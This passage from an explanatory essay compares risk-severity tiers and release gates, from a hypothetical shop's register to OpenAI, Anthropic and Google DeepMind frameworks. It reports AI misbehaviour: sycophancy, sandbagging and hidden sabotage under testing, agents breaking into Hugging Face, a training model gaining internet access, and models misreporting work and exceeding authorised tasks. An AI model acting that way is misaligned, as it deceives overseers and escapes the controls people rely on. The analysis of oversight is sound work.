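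But a stricter label might not have saved Columbia. According to Fox News, a NASA official named Halsell told the investigators that it "would have made no difference", because managers had already ordered a study. He may well be right if the label would have led to nothing more than a study, since a launch-critical tier is useful only if it stops the launch.

### Getting people to choose the same tier

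Written examples help people apply a tier consistently. Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, which illustrates how a company might grade security flaws, describes specific faults at each level, such as a web server that is down for a minute or longer. It also defines vague words. A "common" feature is one that is on by default or reaches more than 10% of users.

The shop could write similar examples for AI severity. "Advice that could kill or permanently injure someone" might be launch-critical, and "advice that could make someone ill for a day" might be high. Two employees could still disagree about what a piece of advice could do to a customer, but they would agree on what "high" means.

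Murphy and Matthews suggest another method, a checklist of 64 factors such as how sensitive the data is or how many users a system has. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one level for each factor that applies. A leak of very sensitive, very valuable data about many users would get at least a 4. This should make ratings easier to audit, but counting factors can give the wrong rating when one factor matters far more than the rest. If the only factor that applied to entry A was that the advice could kill someone, its rating would be 2. Murphy and Matthews allow assessors to adjust the result, and say that organisations still need to test the method.

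For uncertain cases, Chromium recommends rating new bugs more severely, because they may be early signs of a wider problem, and rating bugs less severely if they were in the stable version for weeks or months before anyone noticed. The second rule makes sense for crashes and missing text, which users notice, but it would be a poor guide to entry A, because an agent that gave the toxic advice ten times a year could run for months without a complaint.

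### Does every team get a veto?

If a 5 on any scale blocks a launch, the security team, the lawyers and whoever rates AI severity can each stop it, although none of them is accountable for the lost sales. The shop would also have about six false blocks if 1% of the 600 ratings in a 200-entry register were wrongly set at 5. Averaging each entry's ratings would hide most of those mistakes, but it would also hide the correct 5s.

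The shop can reduce this problem by limiting what counts as a block. Fedora's automatic blocks come from a fixed list, and its rules exclude "I think it is obviously a blocker" as a reason for using that procedure. The shop could require anyone who blocks a release to name the written example that the fault matches and the evidence that would clear it, so a lawyer who was simply uneasy about chatbots could not block a release on that basis.

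It also needs a quick way to settle disputes. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, and anyone with a substantive disagreement can file a formal dissent, which can go up to the head of the agency (NASA, 2023). In the shop, the managing director could hear both sides within two days and decide whether the tier was right. If the director lowered it, the register would show the decision, the reason and the director's name.

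A problem can reach users if no test for it can block a release, as happened at OpenAI in 2025. On 25 April, the company released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, which then flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress, and had no pre-launch test for sycophancy.

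Some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the measurements looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it. Three days later it began to withdraw the update, and it has since called the launch "the wrong call". The early explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together, which is another reason to test the finished product as well as each fix.

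OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. This is sensible, but managers find it especially hard to accept a veto based on a tester's feeling that something is off, because nobody can say what would resolve it. The shop could let testers hold a release for three days on a suspicion alone, while they look for conversations that show the problem. If they find one, they can rate the problem like any other fault.

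## How do frontier AI developers turn separate ratings into a release decision?

The shop's five tiers cover one product with a few known faults. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also have to judge dangers that nobody has seen yet, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for making these judgments.

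OpenAI rates each danger separately and doesn't average the ratings or multiply them as NVIDIA's formula does. Each rating requires its own safeguards, and people then judge whether those safeguards are good enough. Most doubts about the system concern that judgement.

### From one overall level to separate thresholds

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, released in December 2023, staff rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each of several categories, including cybersecurity, persuasion and the model's ability to act autonomously. The highest rating became the model's overall level. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its level after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that level was high or below.

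This was the maximum rule combined with a release threshold, although safeguards could lower a high rating. OpenAI checked whether they had by rerunning its capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. It later called this approach flawed. A model that refuses to answer test questions about weapons looks harmless in such a test, even if a jailbreak would make it answer them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, replaced the first version and still seems to be current. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels because they had played no part in its decisions. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company now asks only whether a risk is high or critical.

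"High" means that a model significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" means that it creates a new kind of danger with no precedent. The danger has to be one of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The shop's gas entry would be far too small to count. OpenAI tracks three categories:

| Category | High | Critical |
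| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Helps someone with basic technical training make a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack by itself |
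| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

These thresholds describe what a model can do and give no probability of harm, unlike the "X% chance of Y harm" that the Oxford memo recommends. They are easier to test, but they don't specify how much risk OpenAI is prepared to accept.

At OpenAI, safeguards no longer change a model's rating. A model that can attack well-defended systems keeps its Critical rating however good its filters are, just as the shop's gas entry keeps its 5 after the fix. OpenAI instead assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

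The safeguards OpenAI requires depend on the risk category. For a High rating in biology, it requires security controls and protections against misuse before release. For a High rating in cybersecurity, it also requires protections against the model acting harmfully on its own, which must be in place before large-scale internal use. For a High rating in self-improvement, it requires only the security controls. If a model is rated Critical in any category, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

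OpenAI's security controls protect the model and the company's systems against intruders and dishonest staff. They include strict access limits, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. OpenAI keeps them separate from its protections against misuse, which makes sense because a thief who copied the model could run it without OpenAI's filters. The security controls are a list of requirements, so a model doesn't get a score for how easy it would be to steal.

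### Research categories

The 2025 revision also introduced "research categories", which resemble the shop's future tier. They cover dangers that OpenAI can't yet measure well enough to track, or that matter mainly because they could weaken its safeguards. The five categories are acting without direction over long periods, underperforming on purpose in tests (sandbagging), self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

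OpenAI's triggers are less specific than the one for the shop's entry E. OpenAI plans to make self-replication a tracked category at some point, and it will decide how autonomy affects its release rules "as this category matures".

Some of these dangers have also appeared in testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without being caught when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, and could sometimes hide sabotage that they had asked for. OpenAI found no sign that the model was more inclined to break safety rules in general. Still, this kind of category needs a response as soon as the ability appears, because the ability undermines the tests for everything else. OpenAI's response to sandbagging requires it to find a test that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

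A model's power to persuade can no longer block a release under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that persuasion doesn't fit the definition of severe harm, so the company now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI first runs automated tests. For each test, it has already chosen a score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study or having outside experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

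If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the residual risk. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes stricter conditions.

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. Leaders can also decide without its Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

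A release decision covers only a particular use of the model. OpenAI has to assess the model again if, for example, it lets customers retrain the model or publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model, which anyone could then copy). NDIA described the same principle for military risk acceptances.

### The first Critical rating

OpenAI had to apply the top level for the first time in August 2026, a few weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 7 August it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

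The framework gave little guidance at this point. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, had pointed out that OpenAI hadn't worked out how to respond to Critical models. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, it was still promising to do so.

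OpenAI stopped only part of its development work. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back its largest training run until 28 August, when it had new safety and security requirements in place, and confirmed the Critical rating four days later. Whether this met the rule on halting development depends on when the new requirements counted as "specified", which OpenAI itself decides.

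OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives strong evidence for the rating. It describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the user's computer. The model also found a way to take full control of a well-defended operating system.

For the safeguards, OpenAI published comparisons with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
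| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused forbidden cyberattack requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems when given very hard tasks | 56% | 0% |

The second test imitated the conditions that led to the Hugging Face break-in, with the usual cyber safeguards turned off. A score of zero is encouraging, but a model that detects a test may behave better than it would otherwise.

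The first result is harder to interpret because OpenAI requires its staff to choose a pass mark for each safeguard but didn't publish the one for refusals. Readers can tell that 91.5% is better than 59%, but not whether 85% would have stopped the release. OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitoring, which should catch some of the requests that the model accepts.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but at first let only a small group of testers use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. A frontier developer can therefore respond to a dangerous rating by limiting who can use certain abilities, as well as by delaying the whole product.

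OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses each category separately. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, has the same ratings except that it doesn't reach High in self-improvement. If each model instead had one overall level, set by its highest category rating, both would be Critical before safeguards, and readers couldn't tell from that level that only Astra needs protections against corrupting OpenAI's own research.

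The ratings are less certain than they look. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that some of OpenAI's biology scores fell slightly, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He suspects the model noticed it was being tested and did worse as a result. This is only a guess, but such sandbagging would be especially damaging to a system of thresholds, because a model that hid its abilities could be released without the safeguards it needed.

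### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Between those two releases, OpenAI stopped a model for a reason outside its three tracked categories. On 28 September, it announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

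According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had also improved in some ways, such as being less likely to give up when a task became hard. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on staying within scope and on telling users what work it had done. OpenAI didn't let the gain in persistence make up for these failures. This was sensible, since a persistent agent that is willing to exceed its authority may do more damage than one that gives up easily.

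The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's gate can stop a product at some commercial cost. But OpenAI hasn't published a pass mark for honesty or for staying within scope, so its next decision is hard to assess. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra while reporting that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work, which sounds similar to one of the problems with GPT-6.1. The newer model may have been much better overall, but outsiders have no common scale for comparing the two.

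### Gates before and after training

A release gate can come too late for a model that is dangerous during training. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test and did not involve customers.

OpenAI now has an alignment test that a model must pass before staff use it internally. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases like those already used in aviation and nuclear power, which are full arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new abilities can appear unexpectedly in AI models.

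Such a case can fail quickly. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* summarises OpenAI's account of an incident on 20 September, in which a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, and has since built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The control helps only if somebody notices the problem, so it depends on monitoring that newer models are getting better at evading.

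Anthropic has also put gates at both the training and release stages. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, no safety incident had prompted the training delay. A condition such as "until the filters improve" works best when it specifies a test result the filters must achieve, because otherwise the people who want to release the model can decide at any time that the filters are good enough.

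### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability with required protections, called AI Safety Levels. If Anthropic couldn't put the protections in place before a model reached the next level, the policy required it to pause development and deployment.

Anthropic substantially rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The current version (2026), in force since 8 July, is organised around a safety roadmap, industry-wide recommendations and regular Risk Reports. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes these reports as assessments of overall risk, published every three to six months, that cover possible threats, evidence, safeguards and a review of past decisions.

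This combines different dangers in an argument instead of a score. A reader can disagree with one step of an argument more easily than with part of a score, but two readers may also reach different conclusions from the same report. Security also has its own requirements. Thezvi writes that Anthropic's security must now protect against insiders, and that Anthropic wants the industry to guard against insiders, including the chief executive.

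OpenAI and Anthropic differ more clearly in who can check a decision. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The trust also approves the choice of reviewers, which is useful even without a veto over each release.

At Google DeepMind, committees have the main role. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes the company's rule that when a model reaches an "alert threshold", bodies such as its AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can) Safety Council review and approve the response plan. A committee spreads responsibility more widely than OpenAI's single decision-maker, but its members still work for the company that wants to sell the model.

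### Risk tiers under the EU code

Developers can follow an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company applies the code, and also covers a similar law in California.

Under this second framework, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Tiers 2 and 3 for cyberattacks use almost the same wording as High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. But the second framework defines serious risk much more broadly. Its definition includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries.

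Before accepting a residual risk, OpenAI considers how likely and how large the harm would be, and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It adds a safety margin, for example by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when tests can't rule this out. It must also write down why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning.

If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI can't deploy the model until it adds safeguards. The limit is a matter of judgement, however, because none of the tiers has a maximum probability of harm.

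The legal framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped from its own framework. OpenAI has no working tiers for this risk yet and thinks monitoring after release is a better remedy than testing beforehand. A company that kept only one overall rating would struggle with this difference, since the same model has to satisfy two sets of categories with different definitions of severe harm.

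### How much discretion is left?

A release decision needs a firm limit on acceptable risk, and all twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues graded scored poorly on defining one.

OpenAI's framework sets fairly specific capability thresholds, such as whether a model can exploit unknown flaws, which an engineer can demonstrate. Its test for safeguards is whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and nobody can show that they do until somebody chooses a number or at least describes an example of what counts as sufficient.

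OpenAI's chief executive also has several roles that a cautious organisation would separate. The company's leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, choose its chair, fund safeguards and make the final decision on release. The shop's product manager had a similar conflict of interest. OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive, but only if it notices the problem.

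A risk officer with a duty to object, or internal auditors who report to the board, could help OpenAI notice problems. Anthropic's original policy required a Responsible Scaling Officer, but OpenAI's framework requires neither a risk officer nor internal auditors. It does require independent audits of security controls. For capability ratings, OpenAI promises outside evaluation only when it thinks a release warrants it and a suitable evaluator is available. Employees can report violations, which is valuable but requires someone willing to complain about their employer.

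OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. The rationale is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little when criminals can use another. The danger is that several companies could each make a small, well-argued reduction in their requirements in response to the others.

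OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared standards partly to avoid this. InfoCom reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before a model passed an agreed level of capability. OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the results are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. A single measure like this might show when a model needs closer review, but it couldn't replace separate ratings for biology and cybersecurity.

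### Outside assessors and auditors

Developers are starting to let outsiders see more of the evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements OpenAI made in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether the safeguards would catch them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

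OpenAI says these agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement the company signed in September. The White House announced on 3 December that six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

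Awkwardly, the companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. The content of the standards matters more than their timing. An auditor can easily check that the Safety Advisory Group received a report before a release and that the chief executive signed the decision. To check whether the decision was right, the auditor would also need the pass marks, such as the refusal rate below which OpenAI would have withheld Astra.
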